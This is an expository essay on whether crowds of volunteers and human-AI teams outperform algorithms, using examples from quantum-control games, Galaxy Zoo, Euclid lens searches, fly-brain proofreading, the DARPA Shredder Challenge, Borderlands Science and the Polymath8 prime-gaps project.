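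Players could now press a button to run GRAPE on their own device and improve a path they had drawn. On a computer cluster, the researchers also used GRAPE to refine the players' original paths, and ran both GRAPE and stochastic ascent from random seeds.

| Problem | GRAPE, random seeds | Stochastic ascent, random seeds | GRAPE on the cluster, player seeds | Players with the in-game optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
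| Bring Home Water | Missed the best strategy | Found it | Found it | Within 1 per cent of the best time |
| Splitting | Found the best strategy | Mostly failed | Found it | Within 2 per cent |
| Shake Up | Best at some durations | Failed | Best at other durations | About 7 per cent slower |

Player seeds refined on the cluster were the only method that came close to the best known result on all three problems. This counts in the players' favour, but less than it seems to, because someone without any players could run both GRAPE and stochastic ascent on each problem and keep the better result. That would match the player seeds on the first two problems. On Shake Up, it would be behind at some durations and ahead at others, and the random seeds reached a fidelity of 0.99 at a slightly shorter duration than the player seeds (0.939 milliseconds against 0.969).

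In Bring Home Water, the best strategy for high fidelity was a back-swing, in which the tweezer starts behind the atom. Each random seed had a new random position at every short time step, so its path jittered. A seed would start with a back-swing only if its position fell behind the atom about 29 times in a row, with a one-in-four chance each time, which has a probability below 1 in 10^17. Players moved a mouse by hand, which draws a smooth line. Jensen and colleagues therefore tried random seeds that held each position for longer. At best, about 3.5 per cent of these led to the back-swing, compared with about 13 per cent of the player seeds.

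However, the researchers thought that seeds made of a few random straight lines would probably have led to it too. If so, the players' main contribution on this problem was smoothness, which a programmer can easily add. As in 2016, the team sorted the solutions into strategies after the computer had refined them, so the result doesn't show how many players drew a back-swing themselves.

The better case for player seeds is that they save computing. In Bring Home Water, 30 seeds drawn from the best ones that players had already optimised gave an almost exact estimate of the speed limit every time. With 30 random seeds, the estimate was about 10 per cent too slow on average, and three trials out of ten produced no usable estimate. Choosing the most promising random seeds in advance helped less than using player seeds. The saving could matter when each run takes days. But the 30 player seeds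 came from a selection of 600, which came from thousands of plays, and the comparison leaves out the players' time.

Stochastic ascent failed on the condensate problems because the atoms in a condensate push on one another. The effect of a time step therefore depends on the state of the whole cloud, and the algorithm can no longer reuse most of its calculation. A method designed for condensates might do better. Jensen and colleagues thought that none of their methods had found the true optimum in Shake Up, and they described the study as a baseline, with standard algorithms and as little expert knowledge in the seeds as possible. The study supports the claim that amateurs' paths are better seeds than random noise. We don't yet know whether they are better than seeds designed by an expert, and the first game gives a reason to be cautious. *Quantum Games and Interactive Tools for Quantum Technologies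 Outreach and Education* (2022), a review that covers the project, says that players can find strategies algorithms may miss, but doesn't claim that players are better.

### Volunteers in a real laboratory

The Aarhus group also let outsiders tune a real experiment, described in *Remote optimization of an ultra-cold atoms experiment by experts and citizen scientists* (Heck, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2018). The apparatus makes Bose–Einstein condensates by trapping rubidium atoms with two laser beams and a magnetic field, then gradually weakening the trap so that the hottest atoms escape. The aim was to get as many atoms as possible into the condensate. The score was measured on the apparatus itself, so it didn't depend on the accuracy of a simulation.

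The group's physicists first tuned four conventional set-ups, one setting at a time. A team of theorists then ran RedCRAB, a descendant of CRAB, over the internet. After about a hundred iterations, RedCRAB had beaten the best conventional set-up by more than 20 per cent, according to Heck and colleagues. *One decade of quantum optimal control in the chopped random basis* (2021), a review of this family of algorithms, puts the gain at more than 10 per cent.

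About 600 volunteers played a game that showed three coloured curves, for the two lasers and the magnetic field. They could bend the curves, submit the result to the laboratory and see how many atoms it produced. Nothing on the screen resembled water or anything else familiar. One of the top players drew on experience as a microwave engineer and treated the experiment as a black box. In a week of open play, volunteers submitted 7,577 solutions, and the best produced about 2.8 million atoms, a record for the apparatus.

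The volunteers' lead doesn't show that they searched better than the algorithm. They could shape all three curves from the loading of the trap onwards, while RedCRAB controlled only the later stage and had to keep the magnetic field at a single value. The volunteers used this freedom in their best solution, which had a smoother transition between the two stages and a magnetic field that relaxed towards the end. They also had far more attempts. Heck and colleagues say that these differences rule out a direct comparison. A fair test would have let RedCRAB control the same curves and make several thousand attempts.

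Researchers have since automated more of this kind of work. Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning in cold atom experiments*, 2024) trained a system by trial and error to control a different kind of cold-atom trap. It cooled the atoms as an experimenter would, could prepare a chosen number of them, and handled disturbances that weren't in its training.

### The same check on proteins and RNA

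The *Nature* study failed two of the five conditions for a fair comparison. Its baseline was broken, and the two sides started from seeds of different depths, which then went through different versions of the refining program. The study met the other three conditions fairly well. Fidelity was measured the same way for both sides and came from well-established physics, and the paper gave the number of attempts, though the huge number of trials only made the broken baseline look more convincing.

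The 2010 Foldit comparison meets these conditions better, though it had only one baseline. The monkey virus protease result depends less on a baseline, because the X-ray data confirmed the players' model regardless of how well other programs might have done.

Eterna's 2014 result is more open to the objection that the algorithms were badly chosen, because a program that could learn from the weekly laboratory results, as the players did, might have done much better than the two programs they beat.

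## What do people still add when they work alongside a machine?

In astronomy and brain mapping, people and models now mostly work together instead of competing. Models go through nearly all of the data, while people provide training examples, settle doubtful cases and measure what the models miss. People also occasionally notice something nobody had asked about. But each galaxy or neuron needs less and less human work, and in controlled experiments, people who had the final say over a stronger model's answers often made them worse.

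### How votes became a model

Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007 with pictures of nearly a million galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers answered simple questions about each galaxy's shape, such as whether it had spiral arms. Dozens of people classified each galaxy, and its label was the fraction who gave each answer. If 30 of 40 volunteers saw spiral arms, the galaxy's score for that feature was 0.75.

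A fraction keeps the disagreement, which a majority vote would throw away, but it needs a lot of votes. If a share f of all volunteers would say yes and N of them answer independently, the typical error in the measured fraction is

√(f(1 − f) / N)

For a galaxy that splits opinion evenly, the error is about 8 percentage points with 40 votes and 22 points with five.

Zoobot, Galaxy Zoo's neural network, learned from these votes to predict how volunteers would answer for a galaxy they had not seen. In the simplest version of the method, the network predicts a share p, and training adjusts the network to make the real votes as probable as possible. The probability of k yes votes out of N is

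C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. Forty votes affect the training more than five do, so the network can use thin or divided votes without treating them as certain. One version, in *Euclid preparation. XLIII. Measuring detailed galaxy morphologies for Euclid with machine learning* (2024), learned from 76,176 labelled images. Its developers used the raw vote counts and gave no extra weight to the better volunteers.

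Zoobot, a machine-learning model, changed how Galaxy Zoo used its volunteers' time. For *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), the team asked for 40 votes on each of the galaxies most useful for training the model and only five on each of the rest. Zoobot then classified all 313,789 galaxies. Its predictions were about as accurate as the votes of 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. Where the volunteers largely agreed, it matched them about 99 per cent of the time.

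Both figures measure agreement with volunteers rather than correctness. If most people overlook a faint spiral arm, Zoobot will learn to overlook it too. The 99 per cent figure also excludes the galaxies on which volunteers were divided, where a second opinion would help most.

A later project, *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), classified galaxies from the Cosmic Dawn survey in two batches. At least 40 volunteers looked at each of the first 16,671 images, and the team used their more than 660,000 votes to adapt Zoobot to the new pictures. In the second batch of 30,676, Zoobot quickly removed smooth, round galaxies from the queue and left the more complicated ones to the volunteers. The team wanted to save time and to keep volunteers interested, since smooth galaxies are dull to classify.

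### A search for gravitational lenses

A massive galaxy can bend the light of another galaxy behind it into arcs or a ring. Astronomers use these gravitational lenses to study dark matter and dark energy, but the lenses are rare. Europe's Euclid space telescope should eventually photograph about 100,000 of them among 1.5 billion galaxies. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of about six weeks through the first 0.45 per cent of the survey.

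| Stage | Went in | Came out |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts for brightness and image quality | 29,767,644 sources | 1,086,556 |
| Five AI models rank the sources | 1,086,554 | 78,214 for volunteers, of which 4,712 also went straight to experts |
| About 1,800 volunteers inspect images | 115,329, including a random sample of 40,000 | 2,650 more for experts |
| 61 astronomers grade the candidates | 7,362 | 497 (250 "confident", 247 "probable") |
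| Software fits a physical lens to the image | 488 | 374 good fits, of which the team judged 315 to be lenses |

The models alone would have left far too many false alarms. The best was Zoobot, which its developers had not designed to find lenses. Only about 150 of its top thousand choices were good candidates. Walmsley and colleagues point out that even a model that is 99.9 per cent accurate would make 100,000 mistakes in 100 million galaxies.

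Volunteers' votes did not all count equally. About one image in ten was a test with a known answer, and volunteers learned at once whether they had got it right. The software estimated each person's skill at recognising lenses as

(1 + lenses correctly marked) / (2 + lenses seen)

and did the same for images without a lens. Someone who has got all eight of the lenses and all eight of the non-lenses right scores 0.9 on both. Every new image began with a 1-in-2,000 chance of being a lens. If this volunteer marks it as one, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

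(0.9 × 0.0005) / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.9995)

or about 1 in 220. Four such votes in a row raise it to 77 per cent. A newcomer who has seen no test images scores 0.5 on both, so the vote changes nothing. Once at least six people had looked at an image, the software dropped it if its chance had fallen below 1 in 100,000. Images that stayed above that level received 30 votes.

The volunteers' screening saved the experts work. Each candidate needed ten expert opinions, so grading everything the volunteers saw from the models' lists would have taken about 780,000 judgements, whereas the experts made 80,009. The volunteers rejected only eight of the 497 candidates that the experts eventually graded as confident or probable.

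The random sample probably mattered more than the filtering. Researchers can't tell from a model's ranking alone how many lenses it has wrongly placed near the bottom. Among the 40,000 images that volunteers saw regardless of rank, 31 were good candidates. At that rate, people would have found about 837 if they had looked at all of the million or so sources, but the search found about 500. The models had therefore missed roughly 40 per cent of the lenses that people could see. The models had ranked 21 of the 31 highly enough for inspection, which means they missed a similar share of the random sample.

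People miss lenses too. Volunteers and experts both became much less reliable as the lensed light got fainter, and in 60 of the 374 good fits, the software revealed a second image of the background galaxy that nobody had been able to see. People also assigned the final grades, so those grades can't show whether the experts improved on the models. Lens fitting is a better check because it tests whether a physically possible lens could produce the picture. It counted against 59 candidates, only seven of which the experts had graded "confident".

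Volunteers looked at about one source in ten in this search, including the random sample. That share would fall to between 0.3 and 3 per cent under the plans for Euclid's first full data release, which the team expected in late 2026. The release should contain about 36 million suitable sources, and the plans assume that volunteers will inspect between 100,000 and a million of them, which is up to nine times as much work as in this search. The team also suggested retraining the models on the roughly 900,000 human judgements from this search, which may reduce the need for volunteers next time.

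### Correcting a map of a fly's brain

To map how neurons connect, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. Its mistakes are either false splits, which break one neuron into pieces, or false merges, which join parts of different neurons. People correct both in a step called proofreading. A single error that cuts off a branch can remove hundreds of connections from the map.

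FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, produced the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the diagram contains 139,255 neurons and took 3,013,513 corrections. At an average of 79 seconds each, the corrections took about 66,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person. An earlier map of part of a fly's brain had taken 50 person-years.

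Some of the proofreaders came from EyeWire, an online game in which players trace neurons through microscope images, mostly of a mouse's retina. FlyWire invited EyeWire's top 100 players to try the new system. Those who joined called themselves Flyers. They corrected neurons, helped identify cell types, wrote a visual guide to the cells and built software add-ons. But paid proofreading teams did most of the correcting, and fly researchers worked on the neurons they were studying. FlyWire therefore shows that a few very good players can move from a game to professional tools, but it doesn't show that a large crowd could have made the map.

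The results were accurate where people had proofread them. When experts rechecked 826 neurons, the earlier version scored 99.2 per cent by volume on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly added parts. But many tiny twigs remained unattached, and only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends of synapses were attached to a proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculated that raising this to 50 per cent would require checking over 700,000 more fragments, and concluded that the improvement would have to come from better imaging and software.

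Software has since begun to attach such fragments. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had made about whether two pieces belonged together while mapping a male fly's nervous system. The network then judged 20,000 other pairs. If 200 of every 1,000 pairs belonged together, the network would pick out about 200 pairs and be right about roughly 180 of them. A person who checked only those 200 would find 90 per cent of the true joins with 20 per cent of the effort of checking all 1,000.

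That 80 per cent saving was calculated from past decisions, and nobody timed proofreaders working this way. (The paper's conclusion gives the saving as 20 per cent, which doesn't fit its figures.) The second test is more convincing because it changed the real map. Huang and colleagues ran the network on about a million loose fragments that no one had examined, and it attached 200,000 of them without a person checking each one. Proofreaders would have needed about four person-years to do the same work. Based on one proofreader's review of a sample, the team expected fewer than 3 per cent of the joins to be wrong, which could still mean several thousand errors. The gain was modest, at 1.3 percentage points of the map's connections. The network did extra work that people would never have done, so it didn't reduce the hours they had already put in.

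Newer models can do more of the proofreading. General-purpose language models still did worse than expert proofreaders in *ConnectomeBench* (2025). By June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues had trained a specialised model on more than 700,000 expert decisions from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue (*ConnectomeBench2*, 2026). It matched human accuracy at repairing false splits and at spotting false merges. Cutting a false merge apart in the right place is harder. *ContactCut* (2026), which presents a new method for this step, notes that nobody has yet shown human-level performance at it. False merges usually take people longer to fix than false splits, so the remaining work is time-consuming.

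The male fly map, with more than 166,000 neurons, came out in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that checking and annotating a fly's brain still takes years of human effort. A mouse's brain is vastly larger. Google Research cut its tracing software's errors by 4.4 per cent by training it on artificial neurons, and estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. Even a model that did nine tenths of the proofreading would leave people with ten times as much work as FlyWire took.

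### Finding things nobody asked for

Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers to classify galaxies by shape. In August 2007, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, saw a blue smudge below an ordinary-looking spiral galaxy and asked on the project's forum what it was. The astronomers didn't know. Further observations revealed a cloud of gas the size of a galaxy. A quasar, an extremely bright galactic centre powered by a black hole, had lit up the cloud from inside the neighbouring spiral. The quasar had since faded, but its earlier light was still reaching the gas. The cloud became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch for "object".

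The green peas took longer to discover. Volunteers kept finding small, round, green dots that matched none of the project's listed answers, and began to collect them in a forum thread, at first partly as a joke. They compared the dots' measurements and worked out how to tell them from stars and faulty images. Astronomers led by Carolin Cardamone then searched the survey's database by colour and found about 250. The dots were compact galaxies forming stars extremely fast for their size, and glowing oxygen made them look green.

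In both cases, people noticed something that didn't fit the question and recognised that it belonged to a new category. A program that only sorts galaxies into "smooth" and "spiral" cannot report that a galaxy is neither. The forum was also essential, because a vote would have recorded van Arkel's smudge as one more answer about a spiral galaxy. But once volunteers had described the peas, a simple colour filter could find the rest.

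Such finds also need people to look at ordinary images. The Voorwerp sat next to a galaxy that Zoobot could probably classify easily, and a system that removes easy galaxies early gives people fewer chances to notice what is beside them. In the Euclid lens search, nobody looked at about nine tenths of the sources. Experts could still mark an image that wasn't a lens as "otherwise interesting". Some of the models ranked odd galaxies highly because they misclassified them as lenses when their training data included nothing similar.

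Anomaly detection is the deliberate search for odd objects. One way is to have a neural network turn every image into a list of numbers and then flag the images whose numbers differ most from the rest. The flagged images usually show something uninteresting, such as a satellite trail or a camera fault, so a person has to say which ones are interesting, and the software uses those answers to improve its next selection. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a tool of this kind, AnomalyMatch, on nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. The search took about two and a half days. The results, announced in January 2026, included more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Most were colliding galaxies and other known types, but a few dozen didn't fit any existing class.

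Two researchers using AnomalyMatch, without a crowd, covered about a hundred times as many images as the first Galaxy Zoo. They still had to look at the top-ranked images and decide what they were. The comparison isn't quite fair to the volunteers, though, because AnomalyMatch learns from examples of what its users consider interesting. It might rank something like the Voorwerp highly, but there is no good test of how often it would miss an object unlike any of its examples. Showing volunteers a random sample, as the Euclid team did for lenses, would be one way to find out.

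### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

These projects can show that a shared system works, but they rarely test whether it works better than the model or the people alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. They distinguished human augmentation, in which the combination does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which it also does better than the AI alone.

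Two tasks in their data show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. The AI helped people, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Identifying birds produced synergy, with people alone scoring 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

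Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to combine experiments with different scores. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What the combination is compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
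| The better of the two, decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where humans were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Popular accounts sometimes misreport the combination as worse than both. The positive result for creating content is uncertain, since it comes from about a tenth of the 370 comparisons and the true effect could be zero.

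How well the combination worked depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. A person who knows less than the AI will often overrule it when it is right. If that is right, a combination that works today can stop working when the model improves, even if the person doesn't change.

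A well-known example is freestyle chess, in which players could consult any computer they liked. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. They were good at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method. People still cite the result as evidence for human–AI teams, but it is more than twenty years old. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is nearly always making a mistake, and the method that won in 2005 no longer gives anyone much of an edge. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, top-level games now almost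 always end in draws.

The experiments in the meta-analysis are also old by AI standards. A later randomised trial, published in October 2024 by Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford, asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This fits the pattern for tasks where the AI is stronger. The trial was small and used written case descriptions, and the doctors had no special training in using the model.

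The average of −0.23 may also be too pessimistic about the astronomy projects. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Galaxy Zoo and the Euclid search divide the work instead. The models handle the images that are easy for them and people see a selection of the rest, so usually nobody has to decide whether to overrule a model.

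Practice may matter as well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same body of experiments and found that most gave people no chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in studies that told participants after each answer whether it was right. Explanations from the AI helped only when participants also had this feedback, and were associated with worse results without it. Because the comparison is between different studies, something else about those with feedback could explain the difference. The Euclid volunteers did get feedback, on about one image in ten, but it taught them to recognise lenses, not to judge when a model was wrong.

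## Does adding more people make a crowd more capable?

Adding people to a crowd helps when each of them has some chance of finding the answer, or a piece of it, and when somebody can easily recognise a good answer. But adding people is a weak substitute for a better method, because each further gain in the crowd's best result takes many more people than the one before. And if people work separately, adding more of them won't solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. In 2025, eight teams of strong mathematicians tried 23 difficult problems, and 15 of the problems were not solved by any team.

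### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose each person has the same chance p of solving a problem, and nobody's attempt affects anyone else's. One person fails with probability 1 − p, and N people all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of the 2010 Foldit puzzles, 8 per cent of players swapped the misplaced strand. At that rate, a group of 20 players would include at least one success 81 per cent of the time, and a group of 56 would do so 99 per cent of the time. Even if each person's chance were 1 in 10,000, a crowd of 30,000 would include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is zero, adding more people doesn't help. Organisers often can't tell whether the chance is zero, because a few thousand failures aren't enough to distinguish zero from one in a million.

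Many searches produce a score rather than a pass or fail. If people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best score rises slowly as the crowd grows. The table gives the expected best score in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean.

| People | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

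The first 100 people are worth 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 9,900 add only about 1.3.

Now suppose an algorithm's average run is two standard deviations better than the average person, with the same spread. About 27 people are enough to match one run. But a laboratory can usually arrange 100 runs overnight, and the best of them should land about 4.5 standard deviations above the average person. Matching that takes more than 170,000 people. If the algorithm were three standard deviations better, matching the best of 100 runs would take over 30 million.

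These figures depend on the far end of the bell curve, where there is little real data. Real scores may also have a ceiling, or a few experts may do far better than a bell curve would predict. The 170,000 only illustrates how the number needed grows, and isn't reliable enough for planning a project.

The figures also assume that people work independently. If a tutorial or shared habit pushes everyone towards the same strategy, the crowd has fewer different ideas. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's scores, the expected best score among 10,000 people falls from 3.9 standard deviations above the mean to 2.7. A group of fewer than 200 people working independently would be expected to match that. Copying the current leader has a similar effect, although it also lets weak players start from a good position.

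People who collaborate may solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, as long as somebody can do each part. If a problem has three steps, and a random 10 per cent of people can do each one, only one person in 1,000 can do all three. Fifty people working alone then have about a 5 per cent chance of a solution. If they can pass on a finished step, and everyone can see that it is right, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. The three Foldit players who produced the model of the monkey virus protease worked in a relay like this.

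### Most volunteers hardly take part

The number of people who join a project is a poor guide to how many serious attempts it will get. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) tracked seven projects on Zooniverse, a platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, for their first 180 days. The projects' 100,386 participants gave 129,540 hours in total, an average of a little under 80 minutes each.

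Participants' effort was very unequal, which that average doesn't show. In each project, the most active tenth of participants made 71 to 88 per cent of the classifications, or 79 per cent on average. Nearly three quarters of participants worked on only one day, and together they did 15 per cent of the work. Activity fell as the novelty wore off, but jumped when organisers sent out a message or the press ran a story.

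The work was still good value, since it would have cost about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that an American undergraduate research assistant earned. It hardly matters whether 1,000 image labels come from one person or from 1,000, but the number of people matters more in a search, because one person's attempts share that person's habits and blind spots. But people who return can improve. Sauermann and Franzoni found that the top contributors were no faster than others on their first day but became somewhat faster with practice. Persuading a newcomer to come back may therefore add more ability than recruiting another one.

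The supply of volunteers is also limited. *Quantifying online citizen science* (2023), which covers more than 14 million accounts over two decades, reports that participation in crowdsourcing projects grew quickly in the early 2000s and later declined. It also reports that the vast majority of participants in online citizen science have a background in science. A project that wants ten times as many volunteers may have to draw on people with less interest and less training than its current volunteers.

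### The Shredder Challenge

In 2011, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published images of five shredded documents, each harder to reassemble than the last. Contestants had to answer questions that required putting the pieces back together, and the first team to answer them all would win $50,000. The documents had been shredded into roughly 10,000 pieces, according to UC San Diego, whose researchers entered.

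A document in 2,000 pieces has about two million possible pairs, too many for a person to check. Software can compare them all, but it easily mismatches torn edges and scraps of handwriting. The winners, a small San Francisco team called All Your Shreds Are Belong to U.S., wrote software that suggested likely matches, and people decided which ones were right. The team completed all five documents in about 600 hours of work, including programming. DARPA, as quoted by the Computing Community Consortium, concluded that the best approaches were "not purely computational or crowd-sourced" and combined the two with detective work.

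The San Diego team relied on a large crowd of about 3,500 people. It put the pieces on a shared online board where anyone could move them, and promised to divide any winnings among the people who helped and those who recruited them. The team started two weeks late but solved the first three puzzles in four days and climbed to second place. The crowd corrected honest mistakes quickly. When someone broke a correct join on the third puzzle, another person usually restored it within two minutes.

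Attracting more visitors did not always bring in more useful contributors. The third puzzle drew about twice as many people as the second, but roughly the same number in both correctly joined at least one pair of pieces.

Sabotage ended the team's successful run at the fourth puzzle. Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned on Me*, by one of the project's leaders, describes logging in to see the pieces scattering across the screen. Over 38 hours, 342 people had made 39,299 moves to assemble them. One attacker destroyed their work in 416 moves and less than an hour, first by scattering the pieces and then by piling them on top of one another. The organisers restored the board from a backup, but further attacks followed. Nearly all the existing volunteers returned at least once, but they worked much more slowly. No new volunteers joined, and the team finished sixth.

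*High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* traces the sabotage to a Bay Area programmer it calls Adam, and reports that some researchers now suspect the wisdom of the crowd is an illusion. That conclusion goes too far, because the crowd had solved three puzzles before the attack and nobody knows how it would have done on the last two without it. The episode does show a danger that the formula for many attempts leaves out. When people make separate attempts, as Foldit players do on their own copies of a protein, a saboteur wastes only one attempt. On a shared board, one person can undo everyone's work, so each new member adds a risk of sabotage as well as extra labor.

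### Four million players and a gut microbe's gene

Biologists compare versions of the same gene to work out how microbes are related, but first they have to line up the sequences. If one microbe has ACGT and another has AGT, only the first letter matches. Adding a gap to the second sequence, to make A–GT, lines up three letters. With thousands of sequences, a gap that improves one comparison may make many others worse.

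Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024), in *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*, gave this task to people playing Borderlands 3, a commercial shooting game. An arcade machine in the game offered a puzzle called Borderlands Science. Each puzzle had 7 to 20 short stretches of a gene, drawn as columns of coloured bricks, and the player inserted gaps to bring the bricks level with matching guides. A simple "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the best immediate move, had already played each puzzle. Its result set the number of gaps allowed and the score to beat.

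More than four million people solved at least one real puzzle, and together they solved over 135 million. The published analysis uses about 75 million solutions from the first year, an average of 43 per puzzle. The researchers discarded about two thirds of these solutions because they scored too low or differed too much from other players' solutions. They treated the rest as votes on possible mistakes in an alignment made by PASTA, a standard program.

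Adding people to a vote has a different effect from adding people to a search for the single best answer. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly between two options, a majority of 43 independent voters will be right about 91 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 9 per cent of the time. Adding voters makes the result more likely to match the typical judgement, which helps only if that judgement is better than chance.

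Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues tested the result by building family trees of the microbes from several alignments and measuring each tree's distance from a reference tree, where a smaller distance is better.

| Source of the alignment | Distance from the reference tree |
|---|---|
| PASTA | 87.2 |
| MUSCLE | 86.1 |
| PASTA with post-processing | 67.1 |
| MAFFT | 66.4 |
| Greedy algorithm | 65.0 |
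| Players | 48.4 |

The players' alignment clearly did best, but the greedy algorithm achieved more than half of the players' improvement over PASTA without any people. The reference tree came from SEPP, a program that adds new sequences to an existing tree, so closeness to it is only a proxy for accuracy. The researchers had also tuned the players' alignment on tree measures like this one.

They also ran a more independent test, based on the idea that a good tree should help to separate the gut microbes of people who differ in health or habits, such as those with and without diabetes. Across 74 such traits, the players' tree gave a more statistically significant result than SEPP's on 13 and a less significant one on 10, which is nearly even. The crowd improved on several programs that build an alignment from scratch, but it didn't clearly beat the best available software.

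The project depended much less on a small elite than most crowds do. Half its players completed at least 12 tasks, while half the players in Phylo, an earlier alignment game, completed at least two. Removing the contributions of the most active tenth of players made the results only 14 per cent worse than removing the same amount of data at random. In Phylo, experts could outperform casual players by up to 40 per cent.

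Making the puzzles easy enough for everyone meant that each one contributed less. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, while Borderlands Science combined millions. An earlier Facebook game about ash dieback disease also showed that there can be little room to improve on a computer's alignment. *Lessons from Fraxinus, a crowd-sourced citizen science game in genomics* (2015) reports that players matched the computer's alignment 78 per cent of the time and improved on it 15 per cent of the time.

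### Narrowing the gap between primes

Mathematical proofs are harder to cut into small, equal pieces, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed trying, with many people posting partial ideas on a public blog. The first of these Polymath projects found a new proof of a known theorem in about six weeks, but several later ones stalled after equally enthusiastic starts.

The Polymath8 project began with one mathematician's breakthrough. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Before 2013, nobody had proved this for any fixed difference, however large. That year, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart.

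Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers. The pattern (0, 2, 6) gives 5, 7 and 11 when shifted by 5, and all three are prime. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is useless here, because one of its three numbers is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if no prime blocks it in this way. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern of 3,500,000 numbers contains at least two primes for infinitely many shifts. The width of the pattern is then an upper limit on the gap between those primes. Other mathematicians could lower the limit by finding a narrower pattern with just as many numbers, or by proving that a pattern with fewer numbers was enough.

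Small improvements soon appeared online. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects participants' accounts of what followed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, organised the effort, which split into five groups. Two worked on estimates of how primes are distributed, and a third combined those estimates. A fourth used the result to reduce the pattern size, and a fifth searched for the narrowest pattern of that size. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. An advance in one group passed to the next and often led to a new record within a day. The bound fell to 4,680 in about three months.

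Then James Maynard, who had recently been a graduate student, found a simpler argument that brought the bound down to 600. He had deliberately avoided working too close to Polymath, and his method didn't need the difficult estimates that had taken up much of the project's effort. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions separately. Maynard joined a second phase of the project, which improved his method and his computer code, and after about eight months the bound was down to 246.

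A large audience followed the project, but Polymath puts the number of active participants at "perhaps a dozen or two". Most were professional mathematicians, although several came from other specialities. An undergraduate who followed the project wrote that students like him stayed quiet because they had nothing to contribute. Emmanuel Kowalski, who joined Polymath8, had briefly followed the first Polymath project without taking part. He thought it had turned out more like an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join than the very large one Gowers had imagined.

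The openness did bring in useful people. One group of experts said they would probably never have published their improvement to a technical step without the project. Dividing the work also meant that nobody had to keep the whole 163-page argument in mind during the research. Somebody still had to check it, and Kowalski went through the draft line by line. He warned that a paper of this length and style could contain serious errors if it were written without a guide as strong as Tao.

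The crowd was therefore very good at getting the most out of an idea, but the ideas that made the largest difference came from Zhang, Maynard and Tao. The record of 246 then stood for 12 years, until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 in August 2026. In *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), she combined the theorem behind the 246 result with newer estimates of how primes are distributed. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, she worked without AI, and the reduction may have been small partly because she was in a hurry to publish.

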